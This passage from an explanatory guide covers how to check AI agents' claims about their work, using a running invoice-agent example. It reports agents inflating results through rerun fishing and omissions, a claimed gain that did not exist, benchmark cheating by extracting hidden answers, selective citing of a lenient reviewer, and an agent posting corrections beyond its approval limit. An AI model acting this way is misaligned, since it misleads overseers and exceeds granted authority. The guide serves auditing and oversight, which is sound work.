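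*Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded* (Theodoro, 2026) compares several incomplete logs to estimate how many actions all of them missed. You can't tell from the estimate when an assumption behind it has failed. In one simulation, the logs lost a fifth more of the actions that one of the sources could not see. The 95% intervals then contained the true count only 18.7% of the time, even though they were barely wider than before.

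### Why two similar models make the estimate too low

Suppose the invoices really contain 60 discrepancies, and ten of them are in blurred scans that neither model can read. The two searches could still find 40 and 30 of the other 50, with 24 in common. The formula would again give 50, because the ten unreadable discrepancies don't affect any of the counts.

This can happen even when the models don't share a complete blind spot. If both tend to find the easy discrepancies and miss the hard ones, their lists overlap more than lists from independent searches would. The extra overlap lowers the formula's estimate of how many discrepancies remain to be found.

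The formula's estimate can be far too low. In *When Does a Second Model Help?*, Song (2026) planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of code and text, then had models review them. One review by Claude Opus 4.6 found 56 errors and one by GPT-5.4 found 64, with 35 in common. From these counts, the formula estimates a total of about 102 errors, which would leave 17 unseen. The two reviews together had actually missed 65. A program matched the findings to the planted errors and nobody checked the matches by hand, so the exact counts are uncertain.

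These models came from different developers, which helped only partly. In Song's data, two reviews by the same model typically shared 52 to 62% of the errors that either had found, compared with 37 to 46% for reviews by different models. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar problem with multiple-choice questions. On one set, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected from random choices. More accurate models made more similar errors, even when different companies had built them.

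Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, use a formula for shared errors that also works for missed discrepancies. If two searches miss shares p₁ and p₂ of the items, and r is the correlation between their misses, the share that both miss is:

p₁p₂ + r√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

When the misses are unrelated, r is zero and the estimated invoice total is 50. Gorbett and colleagues had models judge whether statements were true, using readings of the models' internal activity. The average correlation between errors was 0.36 for two models from the same family and 0.26 for models from different families. With the invoice counts, a correlation of 0.26 would give a total of about 59, and 0.36 would give about 66. Searching invoices is a different task, so these totals show only how sensitive the estimate is to correlated misses.

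Running more models also has limits. In *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit*, Dong (2026) had models from six families read 110 defective programs, each forty times in total. All forty readings missed the defects in 32 of the programs. For 25 of those 32, two model raters judged that the specification did not settle what the program should have done. Another model can't reliably find a breach of a rule that nobody wrote down, so the task contract affects this test as well.

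A second search seems to help more when it uses a different method from the first. Dong also planted faults in 140 data items and compared a model with an ordinary program that checked the items against their documentation. The program flagged 92 faulty items and the model flagged 65, including 45 that the program also flagged. From these counts, the formula estimates about 133 faulty items. The true number was 140, so the estimate was much more accurate than in Song's experiment. This is only one comparison, with artificial faults, but it suggests using a conventional matching program or a person for the second search of the invoices.

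Until then, the checker can report 46 confirmed discrepancies and an estimated total of 50, which is probably too low. Neither number covers the 30 invoices the agent never opened. At the estimated rate of 50 per 1,200, those invoices would contain about one more discrepancy, but they could contain more if whatever kept them off the agent's list, such as an unusual file format, also makes errors more likely. Because there are only 30, the company should have them all checked.

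## Checking figures, measurements and quality (valuation)

The invoice agent reported corrections worth $84,000. The checker adds up the 40 postings in the accounting system's journal, treating increases and decreases both as positive amounts, and gets $81,600. The $2,400 difference comes from a credit note, a supplier's notice that it is reducing an earlier bill. The agent posted the credit note once but counted it twice, under the invoice number and under the credit note's own number.

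The journal therefore contradicts the $84,000. A checker who re-added the agent's own list of amounts would have missed the error, because the agent had listed the credit note twice but added the list up correctly. Recomputing a figure from the records behind it is safer.

A total can also be correct when individual amounts are wrong. The checker therefore calculates the correct amount for each of the 40 invoices from the price on the order and the quantity in the delivery record. After the corrections, the ledger matches the calculated amount for all 40.

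### Four kinds of claim about value

Anyone who adds up the same postings gets the same answer. Other claims about value are harder to settle:

| Kind of claim | Example | How to check it |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | The corrections total $84,000. | Recompute it from the underlying records. |
| Measurement | A new matching script runs 30% faster. | Repeat the measurement under the same conditions. |
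| Estimate | The corrections will save $1 million a year. | Test the method, data and assumptions, make a separate estimate, or wait for the outcome. |
| Judgment of quality | The notices to suppliers are clear. | Have people who know the standard compare the work with it. |

An agent's wording can make a claim look easier to check than it is. The $1 million figure looks like arithmetic because it is about $84,000 times 12, but checking the multiplication can't confirm next year's savings.

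### A figure can match its source and still be wrong

Suppose a truck delivered 100 units but a warehouse clerk recorded 90. An agent that changes the invoice to 90 units has followed its evidence, but the company now owes more than its ledger shows.

NashNova Research's *AgenticFinBench* (2026), a benchmark of 230 financial questions from real requests, uses two separate verdicts to catch this. An automated auditor first asks whether the run record supports a claim. Tool results, retrieved text and calculations on recorded numbers count as support, but the agent's own reasoning doesn't. The auditor then asks whether the claim is true, and looks for outside evidence if the record is insufficient or conflicting. Applied to the invoices, the two questions give these combinations:

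| | True | False | Not settled |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Grounded in the run** | The agent copied the right quantity from the delivery record. | The agent copied a quantity that the clerk had mistyped. | The agent copied a quantity that nobody can now confirm. |
| **Not grounded** | The agent never looked up the price but got it right. | The agent never looked up the price and got it wrong. | The agent never looked up the price, and the order is lost. |

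NashNova Research calls a claim hallucinated only if it is both ungrounded and false. Across the setups tested, 43% to 91% of ungrounded claims were true, so an auditor who treated every ungrounded claim as an error would raise many false alarms. Fact-checking still mattered, because the setup that ranked first on answer quality lost 7.58 points out of 100 after the audit and fell to fourth place.

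The two verdicts also help the company decide what to fix. If the agent faithfully copied a false figure, the error is probably in the warehouse's records, but if the false figure has no source, the error probably came from the agent or its harness. In a comparison of three models in three harnesses, the choice of harness explained 28.6% of the variation in how often agents made true but ungrounded claims, compared with 8.8% for the choice of model. Changing the harness may therefore do more than changing the model to make figures traceable.

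The auditor may refute a claim only with evidence from the period it covers. This rule is also useful for invoices, because a supplier's current price list can't show that a March price was wrong.

### Repeating a measurement

Measurements vary by chance, so a single good result proves little. The research group Epoch AI faced this problem when it tested whether agents could invent a new way to train language models. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each had 3,000 hours of computing time on GPUs, the processors used for training (Owen and Bye, 2026, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*). Epoch compared their gains over an existing method with those of a recent human technique that neither model had seen.

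On a generous reading, Sol's method achieved 35% of the human technique's gain, but it slowed training significantly. When the researchers compared scores after similar amounts of time and counted only the part of the method that the task allowed, the figure fell to 15%. Fable 5's method brought no improvement, although the agent claimed one.

Both agents inflated their results by rerunning nearly identical training, which made a good score by chance more likely. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved versions of the trained model). It mentioned them only in passing in its write-up, and only for some of the measures. Sol omitted its reruns from its write-up.

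Picking the best of several runs raises the score even if the method has no effect. If scores vary by chance with a standard deviation of one point, the best of ten runs will be about 1.5 points above the true value on average. The checker should therefore use the run record to count the runs and look at all their scores, and then run the chosen version again. The new run gives a fairer result because nobody picked it for its score.

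The write-ups also described the new mechanisms in detail, although these had little effect, and barely acknowledged the earlier work behind them. Owen and Bye say the write-ups weren't directly untrue. A later model, GPT-6 Astra, scored higher by partly reimplementing the human technique, which it had probably seen in training, but it didn't mention the technique either. A claim that something is new needs a separate check, because repeating the experiment can't show where the idea came from.

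#### What got faster?

Sol's slower training shows why a reported gain should include the extra time it took. Claims of faster work need similar care. Anthropic has reported that its contributors merge eight times as much code per day as they did before AI, but more code doesn't mean proportionally more research. Thomas Kwa of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, argues in METR's *Notes* that under standard economic assumptions the figure implies that coding agents make individual researchers more than twice as productive. That is a large gain, but the evidence for it is still a count of code.

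A measured speed-up can also be too low. Some software developers refused to take part in a METR trial or kept certain work out of it. METR's February 2026 progress report concludes that the true speed-up was probably larger than the raw data showed.

#### Runs that break the rules

A measurement can depend on which runs the measurer discards. METR tried to estimate GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon, roughly the length of software task a model can complete, measured by how long the task takes a person. *Summary of METR's predeployment evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol* (2026) explains that the model often cheated, for example by extracting hidden code that contained the expected answer. Discarding the runs with cheating gave an estimate of 71 hours (confidence interval 13 to 11,400 hours), according to the trade publication R&D World. METR didn't consider any of its figures for the model robust.

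If a work report gave only "71 hours", the figure would come from a real calculation, but the reader couldn't tell how uncertain it was. The checker should ask for the interval and the rule for excluding runs, preferably one written down before anyone saw the results.

### Why a score inherits the faults of its benchmark

Agents often report the quality of their work as a score, such as the share of tests passed. Rerunning the tests may give the same score every time, but the score is only as informative as the tasks and the grader used to produce it.

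Suppose an agent can solve 80% of well-made tasks, and a quarter of a benchmark's tasks are defective. If the defective tasks reject every answer, the agent scores 60% (0.75 × 80%). If they accept every answer, the same agent scores 85% (60% + 25%).

A quarter is a realistic estimate of the share of benchmark tasks with major problems. In *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models*, Wang, Bianchi and colleagues (2026) had an AI agent audit 34,285 tasks from 168 benchmarks. It found major problems in 8,819 of them (25.7%), such as a missing instruction, a missing tool or a wrong answer key. The share was 13.2% in mathematics, where answers are usually easy to grade, and 38.4% in professional work. Removing the problem tasks raised models' average performance on two well-known programming benchmarks, SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench 2, by 9.9% and 9.6%, and changed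 the ranking of models.

These figures are approximate because the auditing agent makes mistakes. Wang and colleagues compared its findings with fixes that Terminal-Bench 2's maintainers had proposed independently. The agent had found 14 of the 21 problems. Only 14 of its 24 findings exactly matched a fix, although some of the others may have been real defects that the maintainers had missed. People who checked 11 of its findings on other tasks fully agreed with eight. Part of the rise in scores could also come from removing tasks that were hard but not defective.

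*Who Guards the Benchmarks?* (Tu, Wang et al., 2026) describes 12 defects in a benchmark of 102 scientific tasks, and the benchmark's developers confirmed all of them. One task told the agent to analyze one file of heart recordings, but the reference solution used a different file. Another asked for a list of drugs in SMILES, a chemical notation, but the grader searched the list for an ordinary drug name. An agent that followed the instructions would have failed. Both tasks had passed several rounds of human review.

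A benchmark can also lose its value over time. In February 2026, OpenAI stopped using SWE-bench Verified, which it had published. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains that the benchmark was increasingly contaminated, meaning that models may have been trained on its tasks or solutions.

When an agent reports a score, the checker should read some of the tasks it failed and some it passed. Reading only the failures would reveal graders that are too strict but miss those that accept bad work. If the agent wrote the tests itself, the checker should also compare them with the task contract.

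### Three ways to test an estimate

Suppose the invoice agent had added that its corrections would save the company $1 million a year. The PCAOB's *AS 2501*, the American standard on auditing accounting estimates, offers three approaches to testing such a figure, and auditors can use one or combine them.

The first approach is to test the method, data and significant assumptions behind the company's estimate. The agent multiplied $84,000 by 12. The $2,400 error in the data changes the result only slightly, but the assumptions change it a lot. The agent treated every correction as a saving, although some raised what the company owes. If $60,000 of the $81,600 was overbilling and $21,600 was underbilling, the net saving in March was $38,400, or about $460,000 a year. The agent also assumed that March was a typical month and that no clerk would have caught the errors.

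Under the standard, an assumption is usually significant if a small change in it would greatly affect the estimate, or if it is open to manipulation or bias. Auditors often don't test these assumptions properly. The PCAOB's *Auditing Accounting Estimates* (2025) lists common deficiencies at firms that audit smaller companies, and one is only asking questions or repeating the calculation. A checker who did the same here would confirm that $84,000 times 12 is about $1 million but learn nothing about the savings.

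In the second approach, the auditor develops an independent expectation and compares it with the company's estimate. The checker could estimate the yearly saving from how much suppliers refunded each month last year, before the company used an agent. If the estimate is a range, it must contain only reasonable outcomes, since a wide enough range would fit any claim. The checker can reuse the agent's data or assumptions, but only after testing them. It is better to make this estimate before looking at the agent's, because auditors can anchor on the figure they are supposed to test, as the PCAOB's staff warn.

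The third approach is to look at what happened afterwards. By July the company will know how much it recovered from April to June. Later events are relevant only if they reflect conditions at the time of the estimate, which becomes less likely as time passes. If the largest supplier replaced its billing system in May, a fall in errors in June wouldn't show that the agent's estimate was unreasonable in April. A company that has to set its budget now also can't wait for the results.

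When none of these approaches narrows the range enough to be useful, the checker can still report which assumption affects the estimate most, and by how much.

### Judging whether the work is good

A code change can pass automated tests and still be unfit for use. METR asked four maintainers from three open-source projects, who decide which changes their projects accept, to review 296 AI-written patches for SWE-bench Verified tasks. Most of the patches had passed the benchmark's tests, but *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (METR, 2026) reports that the maintainers would not have merged roughly half of those that passed.

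Some patches were badly written or ignored the project's conventions. Others broke something else or didn't fix the original problem.

METR also measured how consistent the maintainers were. It gave them 47 human-written patches that the projects had already merged, without telling them who had written what, and the maintainers accepted only 68%. METR then divided every acceptance rate by 68%, so a model with 34% of its patches accepted would score 50%. After this adjustment, the maintainers' scores were still about 24 percentage points below the test scores on average. Without it, the gap was about 35 points, some of which would have been due to the reviewers and not the agents.

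The agents had only one attempt at each patch, while human programmers can usually revise their work after a review. METR says better instructions might solve many of the problems. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025, and METR's notes up to mid-November 2026 include no repeat of the study with newer models. The exact rate may well have changed since then, but tests still can't detect faults they weren't written to check for.

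#### Two finished papers that the experts rejected

Research is harder to judge because no test can show that a question has a good answer. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two unpublished papers. Each agent had six days, $3,000 for model calls, and extra credit for GPUs. The agents reviewed the literature, repaired faulty computing environments, ran hundreds of experiments and wrote complete papers. The researchers who wrote the original papers then graded the agents' papers as conference reviewers, on a scale from 1 to 6, and gave one a 2 and the other a 1, both clear rejections.

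The researchers found no sign that the agents had hidden or misrepresented experiments, and the agents supplied code to reproduce every result. A checker who confirmed only that the experiments happened and the numbers could be reproduced would have passed both papers.

The step from results to conclusions failed. One agent tried six statistics drawn from inside a model, found that none helped, and concluded that no such signal would help. Viet Nguyen, an author of the original paper, called this "a huge leap". The agent's final internal review had made the same objection. Across fifteen rounds of revision, the agents' internal reviews never recommended acceptance. The agents mostly responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims.

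One outside reviewing tool was more lenient and recommended accepting early drafts. Both agents cited this verdict in their final reports as important context. A checker who reads that a reviewer approved the work should ask how many reviewers there were and what the others concluded, because quoting only the most lenient reviewer misleads in the same way as reporting only the best of ten runs.

The study covered only two papers. The reviewers knew that an AI had written them and may have preferred their own approach to the question. The researchers repeated one of the experiments with GPT-5.6 Sol in a different harness and saw nearly all the same failures. In the summary *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* (AI as Normal Technology), two of the researchers acknowledge that they are known for a particular position on AI progress, which could have influenced the work. The researchers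 published much of the material so that other experts can judge for themselves.

Newer models have also fallen short of professional standards. In November 2026, Epoch AI tested six models on tasks from its own work. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none met the standard Epoch expects of an employee, not even the two that lead its index of AI capabilities. That month, METR had models design new AI evaluations, and its employees considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

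#### A fair test for the supplier notices

The company can use METR's design to judge whether the agent's notices to suppliers are clear. It mixes the 38 notices that went out with notices its clerks wrote last year and removes anything that identifies the writer. Two people who deal with suppliers then mark each notice as acceptable or not, using criteria they agreed on beforehand. If they accept 80% of the clerks' notices and 76% of the agent's, the agent's are about as good as the clerks', although 76% would look poor on its own.

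A model judge could do the first reading, but the company would need to know how often it agrees with these people. Whether an expert should also sign off on the result depends on what the company will use it for.

### Whether the agent really tried

An agent that reports finished work implies that it made a proper attempt. This is hard to check from a single run, because an agent that held back can produce the same poor result as one that found the task difficult.

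Comparing matched tasks can reveal a difference in effort. Suppose a tester gives an agent the same coding tasks in two runs and changes only the stated purpose of the work. The agent completes 60% of the tasks under one description and 40% under the other. A tester who saw only the 40% result might have concluded that the tasks were difficult, but difficulty can't explain the gap between two runs of the same tasks.

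A company can run a similar comparison on its invoices. If it suspects that the agent checks small suppliers' invoices less carefully, it can plant the same price errors in copies of small and large suppliers' invoices and compare how many the agent finds. The invoices should be otherwise alike, and numerous enough that a few lucky finds don't skew the result.

The amount of time and money an agent used is weaker evidence. Both research agents in the study by Kirgis and colleagues spent less than half of their budget for model calls and stopped with hours left, although their instructions encouraged them to use what remained. The researchers attributed this to poor awareness of resources. More spending might not have helped, since one of the agents got a "Weak Reject" in all ten of its rounds of review and revision.

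The invoice agent's run record lists the time spent and the documents opened for each invoice. If the time or the number of documents falls sharply toward the end of the run, the checker should recheck the later invoices first.

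## Checking authority, ownership and commitments (rights and obligations)

All 40 of the invoice agent's corrections brought the ledger to the right amount, but the agent didn't have permission to make three of them. According to the system administrator's list of permissions, on April 6 the agent could post corrections of up to $5,000 each, and anything larger needed the finance manager's approval first. The posting journal shows corrections of $6,200, $7,450 and $9,800. The approvals log, which is complete for that day and which the agent can't edit, has no approval for any of them.

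These postings contradict claim 8, that the agent had authority for everything it did. The finance manager may approve them now, since the amounts are right, and the corrections would then stay in the ledger. The verdict would not change, because the claim is about the agent's authority on April 6.

For an agent's work, the assertion of rights and obligations becomes four questions, and a program can answer only part of each.

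| Question | What a program can check | What needs legal or organizational judgment |
|---|---|---|
| Did the agent have permission for this action? | Whether a valid approval covers the action, its target and its amount | What a vaguely worded permission covers |
| May the user use the material in the output? | Whether it matches known sources, which licenses those sources carry, and whether it contains items such as account numbers | Whether a similar work is legally a copy, and whether the user may use the personal data for this purpose |
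| What has the agent committed the user to? | Orders, payments and accepted terms in the records, and amounts and dates in messages | Whether the wording binds the user |
| Who is answerable? | Whether the records name an owner and an approver | Who is liable, and for how much |

### Five sets of evidence about one claim

Zhao invents a firm that says "a person approves every external email" to show how far records can establish whether an agent had permission to act. The auditable version of the firm's claim covers the agent's external emails with attachments in March, which are checked against version 3 of a policy called P-7.

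P-7 requires each of these emails to fall within a grant, a permission that an authorization server issues and stores. The grant must name the recipient and the attachment's hash, a fingerprint that changes if the file changes. A signed-in person must approve the grant before the email goes out, and a grant that the agent obtained on its own behalf doesn't count. One grant can list several documents for the same recipient, so a person can approve them all at once.

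Zhao then gives the auditor five different sets of evidence:

| State | What the records show | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| A | Only the agent's configuration, which lets it email any domain and includes an approval step | Undecidable for March, because a configuration doesn't record any emails |
| B | A person approved a grant at 10:02:11. The gateway delivered email tx-19 four seconds later, with the same recipient and hash. | This email complied. The March claim still needs a match for every other delivery. |
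| C | Someone clicked a confirmation in the agent's chat window, and the gateway delivered email tx-23. The server's complete log has no grant for it. | This email broke the policy, so the March claim is contradicted. |
| D | The agent's log names no grant for email tx-31, and the firm lost the server's log for that hour. | Undecidable for this email |
| E | The agent's signed log lists three emails, but the gateway shows four from the agent's account. The server has no grant that matches the fourth. | Undecidable for this email |

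In State E, the fourth email has no grant, which violates P-7 only if the agent sent it. A person could have used the same account, so the auditor needs another record, such as the gateway's identifier for the program that sent the email, to find out who sent it.

State A is the easiest to misuse. A company may offer a screenshot of the approval setting to show that humans oversee its agent. The screenshot shows how someone set up the agent, but the agent may still have sent emails that nobody approved.

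### Why a click in the agent's own window is not an authorization

In state C, somebody apparently looked at the email and clicked to confirm it, but the agent's own interface showed the button and recorded the click. The auditor can therefore learn from this record only that the interface logged a confirmation under a certain user's account. A faulty interface could log a click that nobody made, or show the user one recipient and send the email to another.

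An authorization server, which is separate from the agent, requires the person to sign in, stores what they approved, and issues a grant that other systems can verify. Companies have long used a similar control for payments, where one person approves a payment, another makes it, and a separate record holds the approval.

Zhao cites a September 2026 draft on identity management for AI agents from the IETF, which develops internet standards. According to the draft, local confirmations "do not by themselves constitute authorization" and must be tied to a grant from the server. The draft has no legal force, and the rule that every email with an attachment needs a grant comes from P-7. A firm could write a looser policy that accepted any approval by a person. The click would then be some evidence of compliance, but the auditor still couldn't return "supported", because only the agent would have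 recorded the approval.

#### The approval has to cover the details

If an approval records only "send the email", the auditor can't tell which email the person approved. If the approval omits the recipient, the agent could send the document to a newspaper instead of the firm's lawyer. If it omits the document's hash, the agent could send the lawyer the wrong document. In both cases, the log would show an approval and a delivery a few seconds apart.

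Zhao's Corollary 2 covers policies that require a person to approve every action and the details that determine its effect. If the independent records lack such an approval for even one action, no sound rule can return "supported". This applies when only the agent's log records the approval, or when an independent log records it but omits a required detail.

The proof uses Lemma 1 again, because a history in which a person approved the action and its details can leave the same records as one in which nobody did. The verdict isn't automatically "contradicted" either, since that requires a complete approvals log with no matching approval, as in state C.

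If the finance manager's log had contained the entry "large March corrections approved", a checker couldn't have told whether it covered the $9,800 correction, or whether the manager had ever seen that amount. The entry should name the invoice, account and amount for each correction. It could list all three corrections, so the manager would need to approve only once.

The limit also needs a precise rule. An agent could correct an invoice by $9,000 in two postings of $4,500, each under the $5,000 limit. Unless the company says that the limit applies to each posting separately, the program should add up the postings for each invoice and compare the total with the limit.

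Even complete records leave some things unknown. In state B, the server's records show that a person approved the right file for the right recipient, but not that the person opened the file or understood it. In state C, the user may well have wanted to send the document, and the verdict doesn't rule that out.

#### Use a script where the rule allows one

A language model can also check permissions, but it may be the wrong tool. In *Write Once, Check Many*, Nagarajan, Panesar and colleagues (2026) had open-weight models check 300 stored agent runs against rules written after the runs took place. One rule prohibited emails to any address the user hadn't mentioned. Each model's score was how often it rated a run that broke the rule as more suspicious than one that kept it, so guessing would score 0.5. A model with 12 billion parameters scored 0.591 when it read the full run record, and one with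 31 billion scored 0.630.

The smaller model did much better (0.840) when it read a prose summary of each run, which it had written earlier without knowing the rule. For a rule against payments totaling more than $100, all three approaches scored above 0.92.

The researchers used ordinary scripts to produce the correct answers for grading the models. For the email rule, a script compared every recipient's address with the addresses in the user's messages. Two independently written versions agreed on every run. A company can use a script like this instead of a model for any rule that depends only on addresses or amounts, such as the $5,000 limit. Scripts are less useful for rules about what a message means, and the summaries also did badly on those rules.

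### May the user use what the agent produced?

For the invoices, ownership has its usual accounting meaning. A program can compare the buyer named on each invoice with the company's legal name and flag any invoice addressed to a sister company. If the two companies share a supply contract, a person has to read the contract to find out which one owes the money.

When an agent writes code or text, the user also needs the right to use it. Open-source code usually comes with a license that sets conditions. Permissive licenses, such as MIT, mostly require users to credit the original. Copyleft licenses, such as the GPL, require anyone who distributes a modified version to do so under the same license. A company that unknowingly puts GPL code in a product it sells may therefore have to publish the product's source code or remove the GPL code.

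#### Who may sign for the code

The Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system, accepts a contribution only if someone signs for its origin. The contributor adds a "Signed-off-by" line, which means that they agree to the Developer Certificate of Origin. According to the Linux Foundation's *Signed-Off-By Process*, the signer certifies that at least one of these is true:

- They wrote the code, at least in part, and have the right to submit it under the stated license.
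- The code is based on earlier work that, to the best of their knowledge, has a suitable license.
- Someone else, who had certified any one of these three points, gave them the code directly, and they haven't changed it.

The Linux kernel documentation's *AI Coding Assistants* currently forbids AI agents from adding the Signed-off-by line, because "only humans can legally certify" the Developer Certificate of Origin. The person who submits the code must review everything the AI generated, make sure it complies with the license, sign it, and take full responsibility for it. An assistant that finds a bug may write and test a fix but must never send anything itself. According to It's FOSS's *AI Code Gets Approved in the Linux Kernel… But With Strings Attached* (2026), the rule grew out of a 2025 meeting of kernel maintainers and shipped with Linux 7.0.

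A program can check that the signature line is there and that the name isn't the agent's, but the signature doesn't show where the code came from. A developer who submits a function from an agent usually can't tell whether the model composed it or reproduced it from somebody's project. The certificate allows for some ignorance with the words "to the best of my knowledge", so an honest signer can still be wrong.

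#### What license scanners miss

Many license checks start from a project's dependencies, the outside packages it declares. Code that someone copied straight into a file doesn't appear on that list. *Ensuring Open Source Integrity* (Jahanshahi, Vasilescu and Mockus, 2026) traced identical files across nearly all public open-source projects. Of 57,341 pairs of projects where one had copied from the other, only 2.43% had a declared dependency that would have revealed the copying.

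The study also estimated how often such copying might break a license. Among pairs of projects that shared at least ten files, 39.4% were at high risk. This figure doesn't count actual violations, and in 35 million of the 82 million high-risk pairs the legal position is unclear because neither project had a license. The study also doesn't separate code written by AI from other copied code.

Agents rarely add dependencies, so a dependency check often has nothing new to examine. *A Study of Library Usage in Agent-Authored Pull Requests* (Twist and Zhang, 2025) looked at 26,760 sets of changes proposed by coding agents and found that only 1.3% added a new dependency. If the others contained copied code, a dependency check couldn't have found it.

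Other scanners look at the code itself and can report the license, the lines affected and the percentage copied, according to *DevLicOps* (2025). *DevLicOps* recommends blocking any flagged code in a product's core until someone has reviewed it. *CodeGenLink* (2025) describes a tool that searches the web for code similar to what a model wrote and reads the license at each match. Only a few of the links a model provides are likely to be the code's true origin, so a person needs to follow up on any license the tool finds.

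The license stated at the code's true origin can also be wrong. *Open Source, Hidden Costs* (2025), a literature review, describes research that traced most of the intellectual-property problems in generated code to restrictively licensed code inside projects labeled as permissive or public domain. A scanner that relied on the project's label would pass this code.

#### Similar code and derived code

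Even a perfect similarity scanner couldn't settle every case, as a dispute from March 2026 shows. Chardet, a Python program that detects how text is encoded, had always been released under the LGPL, a weaker form of copyleft license. Its maintainer, Dan Blanchard, had Anthropic's Claude rewrite it and released the result under the MIT license. The original author, Mark Pilgrim, objected that the maintainers had no right to change the license because they had seen plenty of the original code. Blanchard disagreed, citing a comparison tool that had found almost no similarity between the new version and the old ones.

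*The relicensing of chardet* (Corbet, 2026) explains why the similarity result doesn't settle whether the new version derives from the old one. If someone translated chardet into another programming language, a tool would find little similarity, yet most people would agree that the translation derived from the original. Blanchard says that the work began in an empty repository and that Claude had instructions not to use LGPL code, but the developer Simon Willison noticed that Claude accessed the old source at one point. Claude's training data almost certainly included earlier versions of chardet too.

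Richard Fontana, an expert on open-source licensing, saw no basis for requiring the LGPL, because nobody had identified copyrightable material from the old versions in the new code. Heather Meeker's *The Chardet Controversy* says this is probably the right analysis under copyright law. Even so, a checker who finds that an agent rewrote someone else's program should send the licensing question to a lawyer, along with the similarity result and a list of the files the agent opened.

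#### Personal data

A program can search the 38 supplier notices for bank account numbers and flag any that don't belong to the supplier who received the notice. It can't reliably apply a rule such as "discloses no identifying information", which Zhao lists as something record checks can't decide. For example, blaming "your night driver at the Leeds depot" in a notice may identify one person without naming them. The company should ask a lawyer or its data protection staff whether it may use someone's data for this purpose at all.

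### What the agent has committed the user to

An agent can commit its user by placing an order, accepting a website's terms or promising something in an email. Orders and accepted terms usually leave a record in another system, so a program can list them and check them against the agent's permissions. Promises are harder to find because they can appear anywhere in a message.

In November 2022, Jake Moffatt's grandmother died, and Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved travelers. The chatbot replied that customers who had already traveled could apply for the reduced fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue. Moffatt booked two flights and applied within a week, but the airline refused. The airline's policy, on a page the chatbot had linked to, didn't allow applications after travel.

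In the small-claims case *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal ordered the airline to pay C$650.88 in damages plus interest and fees, for a total of C$812.02. The airline had argued that it wasn't liable for what its chatbot told customers. The tribunal interpreted this as a claim that the chatbot was a separate legal entity and called it "a remarkable submission". It held that a company is responsible for everything on its website and that customers don't have to check one page against another.

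The tribunal found negligent misrepresentation, meaning that the airline hadn't taken reasonable care to make its statements accurate and that Moffatt had reasonably relied on them. It did not find that the chatbot had made a contract. The airline cited its contract terms but never produced them, so a company that did produce its terms might do better.

Courts elsewhere have not all reached the same result. DLA Piper's *The emerging common law of chatbots* (2026) reports that a German appeal court held the company behind a medical practice responsible for its chatbot's false claims about the doctors' qualifications, although a further appeal is possible. *AI Chatbot Promised User US$14,000, Court Says It Doesn't Have to Pay* (Li, 2026) reports that China's Hangzhou Internet Court rejected a claim from a user whose chatbot had given the wrong location for a university campus and promised 100,000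 yuan if it was mistaken. The court held that an AI can't form a legal intention, so the chatbot's words weren't an offer from the developer, and that the developer had done enough by warning users about errors.

These cases conflict less than they appear to. The Canadian and Chinese decisions both considered whether the company had taken enough care, and the Canadian chatbot was answering a customer's question about the airline's own fares. A supplier who receives a notice from the company's accounts department seems more like Moffatt than like someone who accepted a chatbot's bet.

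#### A promise can bind the company even if the agent had no permission to make it

Agency law, which covers people who act for others, distinguishes actual authority from apparent authority, and *The Bot Gave Away the Store* applies this distinction to customer-service chatbots. Actual authority is what the business allowed the chatbot to do. Apparent authority is what the business led customers to believe the chatbot could do, if a reasonable customer would rely on that belief.

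The checker therefore can't dismiss a promise just because it exceeded the agent's permissions. Suppose one notice to a supplier read, "We will pay the remaining $3,100 by April 15", although the contract allows the company 30 days. The agent's permissions may not cover payment dates, but the supplier has never seen those permissions and has only an email from the company's own address.

A program can extract every amount and date from the notices and compare them with the posted corrections and the contract terms. This would catch the April 15 promise but would probably miss a sentence such as "We accept that the error was ours", which could matter if the two companies later disagree about who should pay for the error. With only 38 notices, a person can read them all and send any doubtful wording to a lawyer. If the agent had written thousands, the company could limit it to approved templates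 that let it fill in amounts but not add promises.

### Who is answerable?

The agent can't be liable, so the records need to identify a person or an organization that is responsible. A program can check whether each action has a named owner, has an approver where the policy requires one, and was taken from an account that nobody else uses, but it can't decide who should bear any loss.

DLA Piper describes a California law, AB 316, that prevents a company that developed, modified or used an AI system from defending itself by arguing that the AI "autonomously caused the harm". The company can still argue that the harm was unforeseeable or that others were partly at fault. Schneier on Security's *If an AI Chatbot Misleads You, Who Is to Blame?* (2026) goes further and argues that the law should treat an AI agent as the agent of whoever deploys it, much as it treats an employee who signs contracts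 in the company's name. Outsiders could then always turn to the deployer, but this wouldn't settle how the deployer and its software suppliers should share the cost.

Responsibility for the three large corrections is also unclear inside the company. The finance manager set the $5,000 limit and may have assumed that the accounting system enforced it. The system accepted all three postings, so it evidently did not enforce the limit. The system administrator may have had no instructions to add that control, and whoever assigned the job may not have known that the limit existed. The checker can document these facts, but the company's management has to decide who should have prevented the postings.

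In the email case, Zhao recommends that the gateway check for a grant before it delivers each email. The accounting system could likewise reject any correction above $5,000 that doesn't include the number of a matching approval.

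## Automated checks and how often they are wrong

A program that rejects any correction above $5,000 without an approval number applies a fixed rule without interpreting anything, so it gives the same answer every time. Most claims about an agent's work are harder to reduce to a rule, and checking them takes more interpretation. The table starts with the checks that require the least interpretation.

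| Kind of check | What a pass establishes | What it assumes | Example from the invoices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed rule | The records meet a condition that someone wrote in advance | The condition is the right one, and the records are genuine and current | Every posting above $5,000 has an approval |
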